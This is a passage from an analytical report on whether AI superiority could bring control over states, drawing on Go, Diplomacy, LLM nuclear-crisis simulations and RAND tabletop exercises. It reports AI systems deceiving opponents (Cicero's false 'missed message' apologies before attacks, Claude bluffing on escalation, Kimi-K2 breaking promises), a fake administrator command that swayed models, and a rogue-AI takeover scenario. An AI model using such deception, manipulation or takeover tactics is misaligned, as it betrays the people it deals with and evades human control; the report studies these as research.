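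The Go attacker could also lose as many practice games as the researchers could fund, while KataGo was frozen and couldn't learn from its defeats. A government can't lose a thousand wars to find an enemy's flaw, and the enemy would be learning too. This weakens the Go result as evidence that a weaker side could resist a superintelligent one, but Leela could also practice without consequences, against simulated humans. A superintelligent actor would need equally good simulations of governments and armies to prepare in the same way, and nobody knows whether such simulations are possible.

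The rules of chess don't let Leela build a new queen, so these games do not test whether intelligence can be used to produce missing resources. The scoring also works against the human, because it counts a draw as half a failure. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves even when far behind. Draws did not help them win the prize, but the equivalent of a draw would be a good outcome for a country defending its independence.

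Both games also have only two players, so nobody can join forces against the stronger one, as rivals can in Diplomacy. And both show everything on the board. In Fog of War chess, by contrast, players cannot see most of the enemy's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game, whose randomised play carries a small risk of losing in two moves to anyone who tries a certain opening. Hidden information therefore leaves even a very weak player a small chance of winning.

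Supporters of the conversion view can fairly say that experts underestimated how large a material disadvantage skill can overcome. For decades, nobody doubted that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent. But on the resistance view, too, skill can make up for some disadvantage. Suppose there is a 25% chance that odds chess measures what matters for control in the real world. If it does, results like Leela's have a probability of 0.9 on the conversion view and 0.6 on the resistance view. If it does not, they have a probability of 0.35 on both. The results would then raise belief in the conversion view from 50% to about 54%. The steep losses in slower games and at larger handicaps should lower that figure.

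Go gives the resistance view a clear example of the blind spots that Weisiger expects in military AI. KataGo plays far above human level, yet it had a flaw that a person could exploit by hand, and three reasonable attempts to fix it failed. This is strong evidence against assuming that an AI system is robust because it usually wins. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligent advantage, because such an advantage by definition includes a large lead in reasoning, and KataGo could not learn from an explanation that a novice understands at once.

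## Diplomacy: winning when others can combine against you

Weaker states can join forces against the strongest one, and they have often done so. Political scientists call this *balancing*. It is a large part of the case for resistance, because a state that could beat any single rival might still lose to all of them together. Players can't balance in chess or Go, but they can in the board game Diplomacy, which several AI systems have played against people and against each other.

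### How the game works

Each of the seven players controls a European power in 1901. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 contain a *supply centre*. A power starts with three or four centres and can keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. Before each move, the players negotiate in private, and none of their agreements are binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once.

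A player who wants to expand often has to persuade a neighbour to help, because a lone army can't drive out another lone army, however well its owner plays. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an article about games between AI models, explains that each unit has a strength of 1 and each unit that supports it adds 1. The side with more strength wins, and there are no dice.

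The target of 18 centres is just over half of the 34, so a winner can keep more units than everybody else combined. Until then, the other players could outnumber the leader if they all worked together. They may not, because only one of them can win and each would rather somebody else did the fighting.

### Cicero

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game in ordinary English. Its planning software chooses a set of moves. A language model then writes messages that fit those moves, and a filter discards any message that would harm Cicero's position. The language model learned from records of human games. It has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by 2026 standards.

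Cicero played in an online league where the other players didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). That result is excellent but not crushing, because an average player in a seven-player game can expect about a seventh of the points, and twice that is less than a third.

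The league games also stopped at a fixed date, 1908 on the game's calendar, so nobody found out how long Cicero's leads would have lasted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the cutoff helped Cicero. A reader replied that it probably hurt Cicero, because the program was good at endgames.

### Cicero against players who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 more games and told the players in advance that they would face a program. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Players had ten minutes for each round of moves. A game typically ended after 14 rounds, or seven years on the game's calendar.

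Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games, and its chance of winning 20 or more would have been about 1%, so its skill did make a difference. It also had a slight disadvantage in which powers it was assigned, since people played France, the easiest power, in 14 of the 24 games.

The size of Cicero's advantage depended on which power it played. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people. As Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets carefully, Cicero averaged 4.1, compared with 3.9 for people.

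Human players also worked out fairly quickly which of their opponents were programs. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the players' guesses from 0 to 1, combining the share of programs they caught with the share of their accusations that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first round to 0.81 by the end. So the players knew that a strong program was present and had a good idea which opponent it was, which is what they would need to know to combine against it.

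But on average, fewer than three people faced more than four copies of Cicero. A human alliance would usually have been the smaller side, and it would have had to stop several strong opponents instead of one. These games show that Cicero was the better player, but they don't show whether six rivals who have spotted a much stronger player can stop it. The league came closer to that situation, but its players didn't know they were facing a program.

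### Tactics or talk

Cicero might have won by talking people into helping it or by choosing better moves. To separate the two, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their intended moves before each round of talks. They counted persuasion as successful when a player made a move that they had not planned and that someone else had suggested. They also counted broken commitments, where a player agreed to a move and then did something else.

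| From and to | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages followed by a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. The figures for commitments are rougher, because the researchers' software was right only about half the time when it flagged a broken commitment.

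Suspicion probably explains part of the gap in persuasion. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, although Cicero seems to have broken its word less often. They also admitted to lying more to Cicero, in about 5% of the messages they sent it and about 2% of those they sent to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues give these rates as 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. These results fit Weisiger's expectation that people will resist messages from an enemy's AI system, though this experiment can't separate distrust of programs from poor arguments.

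The researchers then had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with three copies able to send messages and four playing in silence. Some of the talking copies used full English, some could only send messages about game actions, and some sent random messages from old games. Language made hardly any difference. The copies limited to messages about game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 centres over those sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Copies gained 2.8 centres from playing France instead of Russia, a middling power.

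This is good evidence that Cicero won mostly through its choice of moves. However, copies of Cicero rarely acted on anybody's suggestions, so their games are a poor test of whether talk matters in Diplomacy.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in about 4,000 games between humans. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres in the same game year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Winners used more of these tactics than losers, even when both held the same number of centres.

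These links are weak, however. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains, and software that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Causation may also run the other way. A player who already has a good ally has more reason to discuss moves in detail, and will gain centres because of the alliance. Talkative players also use more of every tactic, so the labels may partly measure how much people write.

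### How a stronger player avoids a coalition

If Cicero wasn't especially persuasive, it had to avoid giving its rivals a reason to combine against it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes how it did this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour.

Cicero's messages had to match its planned moves, so it generally didn't lie about them. But when it was about to attack a player, every honest message would have given the plan away, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. To keep working with that player, it often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Players tended to accept this as a mistake. Zijlstra adds that the excuse stopped working if Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

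Meta also built Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the game in which players can't talk and have to guess each other's intentions from their moves. Its most surprising opening was to play Germany as a naval power. Germany usually relies on armies, and fleets can't protect its western border, so France could have defeated the plan by attacking early. But most French players left Germany alone because they didn't see a Germany that had built mostly fleets as a threat.

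In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and occupied one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which experienced players normally treat as an act of war. It then built fleets, which were less threatening to him, and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. Zijlstra read this as an offer to work together. He left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

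These examples matter for the resistance view because weaker players don't automatically balance against a stronger one. They have to notice the threat, agree on who it is and trust each other enough to act. A player who plans better can interfere with all of this, as Diplodocus did without sending any messages.

Dharna and colleagues also selected these stories for being surprising, and nobody has counted the games in which France did attack the German fleets. Zijlstra adopted a milder form of the program's style, giving up home centres under attack to seize safer ground, and says this helped him match Diplodocus for a long time in one tournament. Part of Diplodocus's lead came from ideas that a good human player could copy after seeing them.

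### Does a growing army turn others against you?

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model that anyone can download. The games ended no later than the in-game year 1925, and a model's score combined how long it survived, how many centres it held and how early it won. Larger models generally did better.

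After each round of talks, every player rated its relations with the others from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). As a player's army grew, the other powers' ratings of it typically fell, which looks like balancing. However, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the longer preprint of the same study, reports that leading players increasingly rated everyone else as enemies while the others' opinions of them stayed more neutral, so much of the hostility came from the stronger players.

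The ratings also don't measure attacks, and there are signs that the weaker players did little to stop a leader. Small models often ordered their units to stay where they were. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand constant attack, Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning 3 games out of 10 to winning 9. A player that can improve this much just by attacking more probably isn't facing opponents who are good at joining forces.

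In one game in the preprint, a weaker player gave in instead of looking for help. OpenAI's o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire with Turkey, played by Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi-K2 could have defended itself but handed the city over. Russia moved on Ankara the next turn, and by the autumn of 1905 Turkey had no centres left. Kimi-K2, which had bullied weaker opponents and broken agreements with them, accepted defeat graciously and passed useful information to Russia.

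Here a player clearly complied with a stronger one on a matter of survival, which makes the case more interesting than most wins. But the researchers chose it as an illustration, and a model trained to be helpful may give in more easily than a government would.

Duffy and colleagues also tested directly whether talk can break up a coalition. In their setup, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to win them over using a particular method. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness hardly worked. Lies led the other powers to soften their rating of Turkey 11% of the time, and a fake command from an administrator to obey Turkey did so 31% of the time.

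Mistral-Small, another small model, played all of Turkey's opponents. A trick that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on all of them, a weakness that a coalition of different people doesn't have.

### Did friendship hold o3 back?

o3 and Kimi-K2 had the two highest scores in the main test, but they got there differently. o3 stayed on good terms with other powers while building a large army, and Kimi-K2 was much less popular. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's friendships were slowing it down, by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. So they had both models play the same test again without any talk. o3 now led by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when players could negotiate.

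If this explanation were right, a leader would have to choose between keeping others friendly and taking what they have, even when the others are too weak to resist.

The results are only weak evidence that talk closed the gap between the two models. If the models were equally good without talk, a gap of at least 3.1 points would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (a *p*-value of 0.021). If they were equally good with talk, a gap of at least 0.65 points would arise by chance 79% of the time. But a *p*-value of 0.79 for so small a gap implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.4 points. The true gap with talk could therefore plausibly be anything from −4 to 5.5 points, a range that includes the 3.1-point gap measured without talk.

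The right comparison is between the two gaps, which differ by about 2.5 points with a standard error of about 2.7. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large. Twenty games per model were too few to show that talk changed anything.

Even if the change was real, talk might have caused it by helping Kimi-K2 deceive others instead of by holding o3 back. Kimi-K2 broke about half of its promises, the most of the four models that Duffy and colleagues checked. In its dealings with Turkey, o3 took a city in exchange for peace and then attacked, which doesn't look like reluctance. Testing whether talk held o3 back would require counting how often it passed up a good attack on a friend.

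### Newer models against people

No one seems to have published a match between a 2026 frontier model and expert Diplomacy players. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing, a simpler alliance game in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player secretly aims to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories next to their own, and they can make non-binding private deals and send troops to help an opponent.

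Forty students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three AI models of varying strength. They won 41.5% of the games, while a player of average ability would win 25%. AI models playing from the same starting positions as the people won 22.0% on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's best models at the time, won 44.6%. So in spring 2026 a leading model was about as good as an educated beginner. The comparison is indirect, because the people and the model did not always face the same opponents.

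The people also promised to send troops less often, about once for every 17 deals, while the average AI player did so roughly once for every three. They accepted 56% of deals without making a counteroffer, compared with 68% for the average AI player.

O'Neill and colleagues then changed the AI players' instructions. A player that couldn't negotiate won 12.3% of its games, compared with 22.2% for an ordinary one. Telling the ordinary player to bargain harder raised its win rate to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive others when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%.

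Talking clearly helped players more here than in Cicero's games against itself, partly because O'Neill and colleagues simplified the board to make negotiation matter more than planning. The benefit of deception may also depend on the game being short. A player who has cheated everyone and reached the goal never has to deal with them again, whereas a government would have to deal with the same neighbours the following year.

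### From the board to a world of rival states

Alliance games give the conversion view some support that chess and Go cannot, because they show that rivals who are free to combine against a stronger player often fail to do so. This happened in Wongkamjan's games even though the rivals knew the stronger player was there. This is evidence against assuming that balancing is automatic.

This supports the conversion view only modestly, though, because the resistance view is also consistent with some coalitions failing to form and with a better player winning more often than others. If a record like Cicero's had a probability of 0.8 on the conversion view and 0.7 on the resistance view, it would raise belief in the conversion view from 50% to only about 53%, before allowing for the difference between a game and the world. The evidence would have been stronger if a single copy of Cicero had kept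 winning against six experts who knew which player it was.

Diplomacy experiments also haven't tested a player with a large lead in both choosing moves and persuasion, which a superintelligent advantage would include. Cicero was better than most people at choosing moves but worse at persuasion.

As in chess, players in Diplomacy can't invent stronger pieces. Every unit has a strength of 1 for the whole game, so numbers matter a great deal and two weak players can stop a strong one. If the leader's forces were decades ahead, as Aschenbrenner imagines, the combined size of its rivals' armies would be a poor guide to who would win. In this respect, the game makes balancing against a leader look more effective than it might be.

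Players also cannot create new resources. The number of centres is fixed, so once the few unclaimed ones are gone, a player can grow only by taking centres from others, and everyone can see this happen. A company or state with a superintelligent advantage might become far stronger through research and trade before taking anything from anyone. Its rivals could find it harder to agree on when to act, or they might act early because they feared what was coming, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

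In other ways the game makes control look too easy. A captured centre supports its new owner's army by the end of the year, and nobody there refuses to work, hides weapons or rebels, so the owner doesn't need to leave troops behind to keep order. The game also ends when a player reaches 18 centres, so the winner never has to govern the countries it has taken or hold them against a later revolt.

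## AI models playing rival leaders in nuclear crises

A leader who wants something from a nuclear-armed rival usually has to rely on threats, whereas a Diplomacy player can take a province by force. Strategists call it *compellence* when a threat aims to make an opponent change what it is doing, and deterrence when it aims to stop the opponent from acting. Successful compellence is a form of control, since the opponent gives up something it would otherwise have kept.

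*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how AI models handle such threats. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models lead rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. He found that threats seldom made an opponent back down and that no model made a concession.

### A ladder with thirty rungs

Payne modelled his two invented states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta has 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Each turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action. The signal need not match the action, so a model can bluff. Both sides move at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until both have moved.

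The models choose from a ladder of 30 options, which runs from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions. After each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gains territory, and the bigger the gap between the two choices, the more it gains. A lead of five points ends the game. Nuclear moves also carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushes them up one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knows it was accidental.

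Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | With a deadline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude won its open-ended games partly through deception. On the low rungs of the escalation ladder, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. On rungs valued from 200 to 500, which include a nuclear test and a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 usually held back in these games, even when it was losing, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely.

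When games had deadlines, Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat on turn 18 but attacked only with conventional forces. On turn 19 it chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and had predicted a conventional offensive.

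These samples are very small, and both reversals include the same games between Claude and GPT-5.2, which Claude won 3–0 without deadlines and lost 0–3 with them. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still divide each model's wins and losses this unevenly about 6% of the time. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one story the enemy is about to launch a first strike, and in another it is plotting to overthrow the government. Either might make a player more aggressive even without a time limit.

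### What the 95% refers to

News reports often say that the models went nuclear in 95% of games, but they disagree about whether this means threats or detonations. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling in its headline, but quotes Payne applying it to the use of tactical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* describes at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

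Payne reports that at least one side hinted at using nuclear weapons in every game, and that both sides did so in 95% of games. He also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, which he defines as any action with a value of 450 or more. The action at 450 is a strike on a military target, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against the enemy's homeland. A game could therefore count as nuclear use without a detonation, and fewer than 20 games may have had one.

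Counting games rather than choices also makes these actions look more common than they were. The models made 658 choices in total. An appendix to the paper lists 28 choices at 450 or above that came before the last turn of a game, and the last turns can have added at most 42 more, so no more than about 11% of choices were at that level. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less severe choices.

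### Threats that did not bring compliance

The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). The opponent moved to a lower rung on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). Opponents moved down 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions of any kind, including signals. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in his main text and 14% (4 out of 28) in the appendix. In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he instead gives the 25% figure for tactical use.

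These low rates don't show that threats backfired. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% of responses to conditional threats include opponents who stayed where they were. He also gives no comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. If opponents moved down on only 10% of those turns, the threats worked quite well, but if they moved down on 40%, the threats made things worse.

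These rates also leave out the most successful nuclear moves, because a move that won enough territory ended the game before the opponent's response could be measured. GPT-5.2, which often failed to carry out its threats, made 241 of the 285 threats. But Claude's 34 threats did hardly better, as the opponent de-escalated after 29% of them.

The ladder had eight options for giving ground, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was "Return to Start Line", in which all forces return to their pre-crisis positions. Models chose it 45 times, about 7% of all choices. Payne does not count this as accommodation, but it can be a real concession. The American-led coalition demanded a return to the start line when it told Iraq to leave Kuwait. Knowing how many of the 45 choices followed a threat would help show how many were concessions.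 At least one did not follow a threat, because Claude opened a game with it.

Payne describes nuclear weapons in these games as tools of compellence because they gained territory. But a player who takes ground from an opponent that keeps fighting has used force without compelling the opponent to do anything. Claude won every open-ended game against the other models without getting a concession from any of them.

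### Why nobody gave way

The rules gave players little reason to yield. If one side chose a limited nuclear strike, the other lost less territory by answering with a nuclear threat than by making a concession, because the threat's rung was closer to the strike's. A concession reduced the damage to the conceding side's forces, but the scoring gave no points for saving lives or reaching a peaceful settlement. The models couldn't see the values of the rungs, but they could see how much territory they had lost.

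Payne also warned the models against backing down. In the alliance scenario, he told them that looking weak would make their partners defect. In the minerals scenario, the loser gets nothing. The first-strike scenario includes the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A model that never gives ground in such scenarios may just be following the role it was given.

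A related criticism is that the Cold War setting steered the models. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. This is a good reply for behavior that differed, such as how far the models would escalate, but not for concessions, where all three behaved alike.

He suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that models may believe any concession would ruin their reputation. Neither explanation can be true of all models in all games. In the Diplomacy game described earlier, Kimi-K2 gave up a city it could have defended because o3 demanded it.

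### What sets off escalation

Researchers had already seen models escalate in simpler simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by the same model. Every model escalated, often through arms races and in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

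In that experiment, another language model decided the results of each country's actions. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that this kind of refereeing can make a simulation escalate, whatever the players intend. Payne avoided the problem by using fixed formulas.

Unlike Payne, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with people, giving language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario with no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes a more cautious sentence from the study, which states that models "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affect them significantly.

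Ankit Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, think the cause is the text models are trained on. They argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them.

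Panda and Reddie also consider it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement. In their view, Payne's results are about language models and offer little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne largely agrees that he is studying "machine psychology", though he hopes models could stand in for people once researchers know where the two differ.

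Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reply that leaders will increasingly make decisions with AI systems, so how those systems behave in a crisis is worth studying for its own sake. They also doubt that training texts are the main cause of escalation. Their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a game in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, have a long-standing border dispute. The AI players chose their own goals and described their moves in their own words.

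The first version of this game had some nuclear demonstrations but no war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

This evidence suggests that the goal matters more than the weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also changed both the goals and the way players made moves, so they admit they cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the two separately.

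Instructions and training texts could both affect a model's choices. A model told to win may fall back on what it has read about winning, the texts that worry Panda and Reddie. League and Dawson saw something similar in their Napoleonic games, where the AI player leading France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. The language of the prompt can matter too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese.

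Jensen and colleagues also asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a leader should do in 76 crises. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers. The highest rate for an actual strike was 1.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, and if each had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include one. The actual share was much higher, which suggests that the contest itself, with its scoring and deadlines, made the models more likely to choose a strike.

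Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. Six games between two models are therefore too few to establish how either usually behaves.

### Players of nearly equal strength

Payne's games don't test whether much better play brings compliance, because no player was much better than the others. GPT-5.2 split its games evenly with both rivals, and the most one-sided pairing, Claude against Gemini, ended 5–1. Under both the conversion view and the resistance view, near-equals with large nuclear arsenals would be expected to hold out against each other, so the lack of concessions is only weak evidence for the resistance view. If it had a probability of 0.8 on the conversion view and 0.9 on the resistance view, it would lower belief in the conversion view from 50% to about 47%, before allowing for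 the differences between the game and the world.

No player won any concessions, so we can't tell from the results whether the players were too weak to make their opponents yield or the opponents would never have yielded to anyone. If stronger players had won more concessions, that would suggest that skill can bring compliance. To test this, researchers would need to match opponents who sometimes yield against increasingly able rivals.

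Payne concludes from GPT-5.2's record that capability is worth nothing without the will to use it. The model lost its open-ended games despite having the stronger nuclear forces, and won most of its other games once it was willing to use them. Baldwin also gives lack of will as one reason strong actors fail. But the rules guaranteed much of GPT-5.2's record, because they gave territory to whoever chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder, so a player who held back lost ground however good its judgement.

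The game also leaves out most of what a superintelligent advantage might add. Neither side could invent a missile defence, find the other's submarines or disable its command systems, so the game doesn't test whether a great lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a question on which Weisiger and Aschenbrenner disagree. The allies in the stories are not players, and nobody can join forces against the leading side.

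The games also didn't require any person to decide whether to give in. People might yield more readily than these models because they fear for their families, or less readily because they would rather die than submit. Exercises with officials and experts, and the record of real nuclear threats, are better evidence of how people would respond than games between models.

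## Tabletop exercises with officials and experts

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. A facilitator describes the situation, the players discuss it and choose what to do, and the facilitator tells them what happens next. Officials and experts, some of whom have advised presidents in real crises, play the roles that models played in Payne's games.

In a tabletop exercise, someone has to decide whether each player's action works. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways of doing this. In the simplest exercises, the designers write the whole story in advance, and the players' choices only prompt discussion. In others, the facilitator rules on each action, sometimes using a table of each side's resources. Large wargames may have a separate team of umpires, called the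 "white cell". In an exercise about advanced AI, whoever decides whether actions work also decides how powerful the AI is.

### A rogue AI that the players could not stop

RAND, an American policy research organisation, had held 52 sessions of its AI crisis exercises by October 2025, using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. Each session lasts two hours and has two turns. In most of the published scenarios, participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

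In one scenario, an unknown attacker strikes driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

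*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of this scenario. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the fourth run. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

The designers had written the second turn in advance, so the players could not have prevented it, and its outcome is not evidence about whether a rogue AI would win. Many players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, given how far this one had already spread. They were only working out what followed from the scenario, and would presumably have been much more hopeful if the agents had been confined to a single data centre.

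The players' own decisions are better evidence because nobody scripted them. In every run, their preferred response to the first attack depended on who they thought was behind it. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help.

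An AI system that made its attack look like a rival state's might therefore set its opponents against each other before they knew the AI existed. This favours the conversion view, because it would delay any coalition against the AI. But the designers also wrote the confusion about the attacker into the story. The exercise shows how damaging such confusion would be, while real incidents with AI agents are better evidence of how long it would last.

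Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it, because it would need help from the companies that build and run the machines, some of them foreign. Once they knew about the rogue AI, every group also wanted to attack it but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate any of this.

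Every group also said that it would need to work with China against the rogue AI. This supports the resistance view, since it suggests that even bitter rivals might cooperate against a common threat. However, nobody played China, so nobody could refuse or ask for something in return. Smith and colleagues describe their report as an initial view. They may repeat the exercise with players who can trace an attack quickly, which would help show whether this changes their decisions.

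### Governments that need the developer's help

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released a model that anyone could download and run, with the same abilities and few safeguards. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but almost none over the new model, because anyone could copy it.

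The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis instead of responding to them. They had no independent way to find out how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. They needed help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow to be useful during the crisis.

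These findings favour the conversion view if the developer or its AI system holds the lead, because a slow and badly informed government would be easier to outmanoeuvre. They favour the resistance view if a government holds the lead, because a state whose lead depends on a private company's model may be slow to use it for the same reasons these officials were slow to restrain FlowGPT. But nobody in this scenario was trying to gain control of a country, and officials might act faster if somebody were.

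In another RAND scenario, players argued about whether an advantage in AI would bring control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. The players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then claimed to have already developed AGI and asked for government support.

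Players who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. So officials' beliefs about whether an advantage would bring control could affect how they act in a crisis. The exercise ended before anyone found out what the advantage was worth, so the players' disagreement is not evidence for either view.

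RAND has used the same format for other dangers. Girven lists *Cyber Surprise* among the scenarios whose reports had not been published as of October 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. Girven writes that the goal of the series is "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises suit that goal, because a government that discovers it can't shut down its robots has learned something useful even if no AI system ever attacks it.

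### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Players have more influence over the story in Intelligence Rising, a game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped design. They ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the United States, China and leading AI companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides which kinds of AI research to pursue. The final stage of research is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

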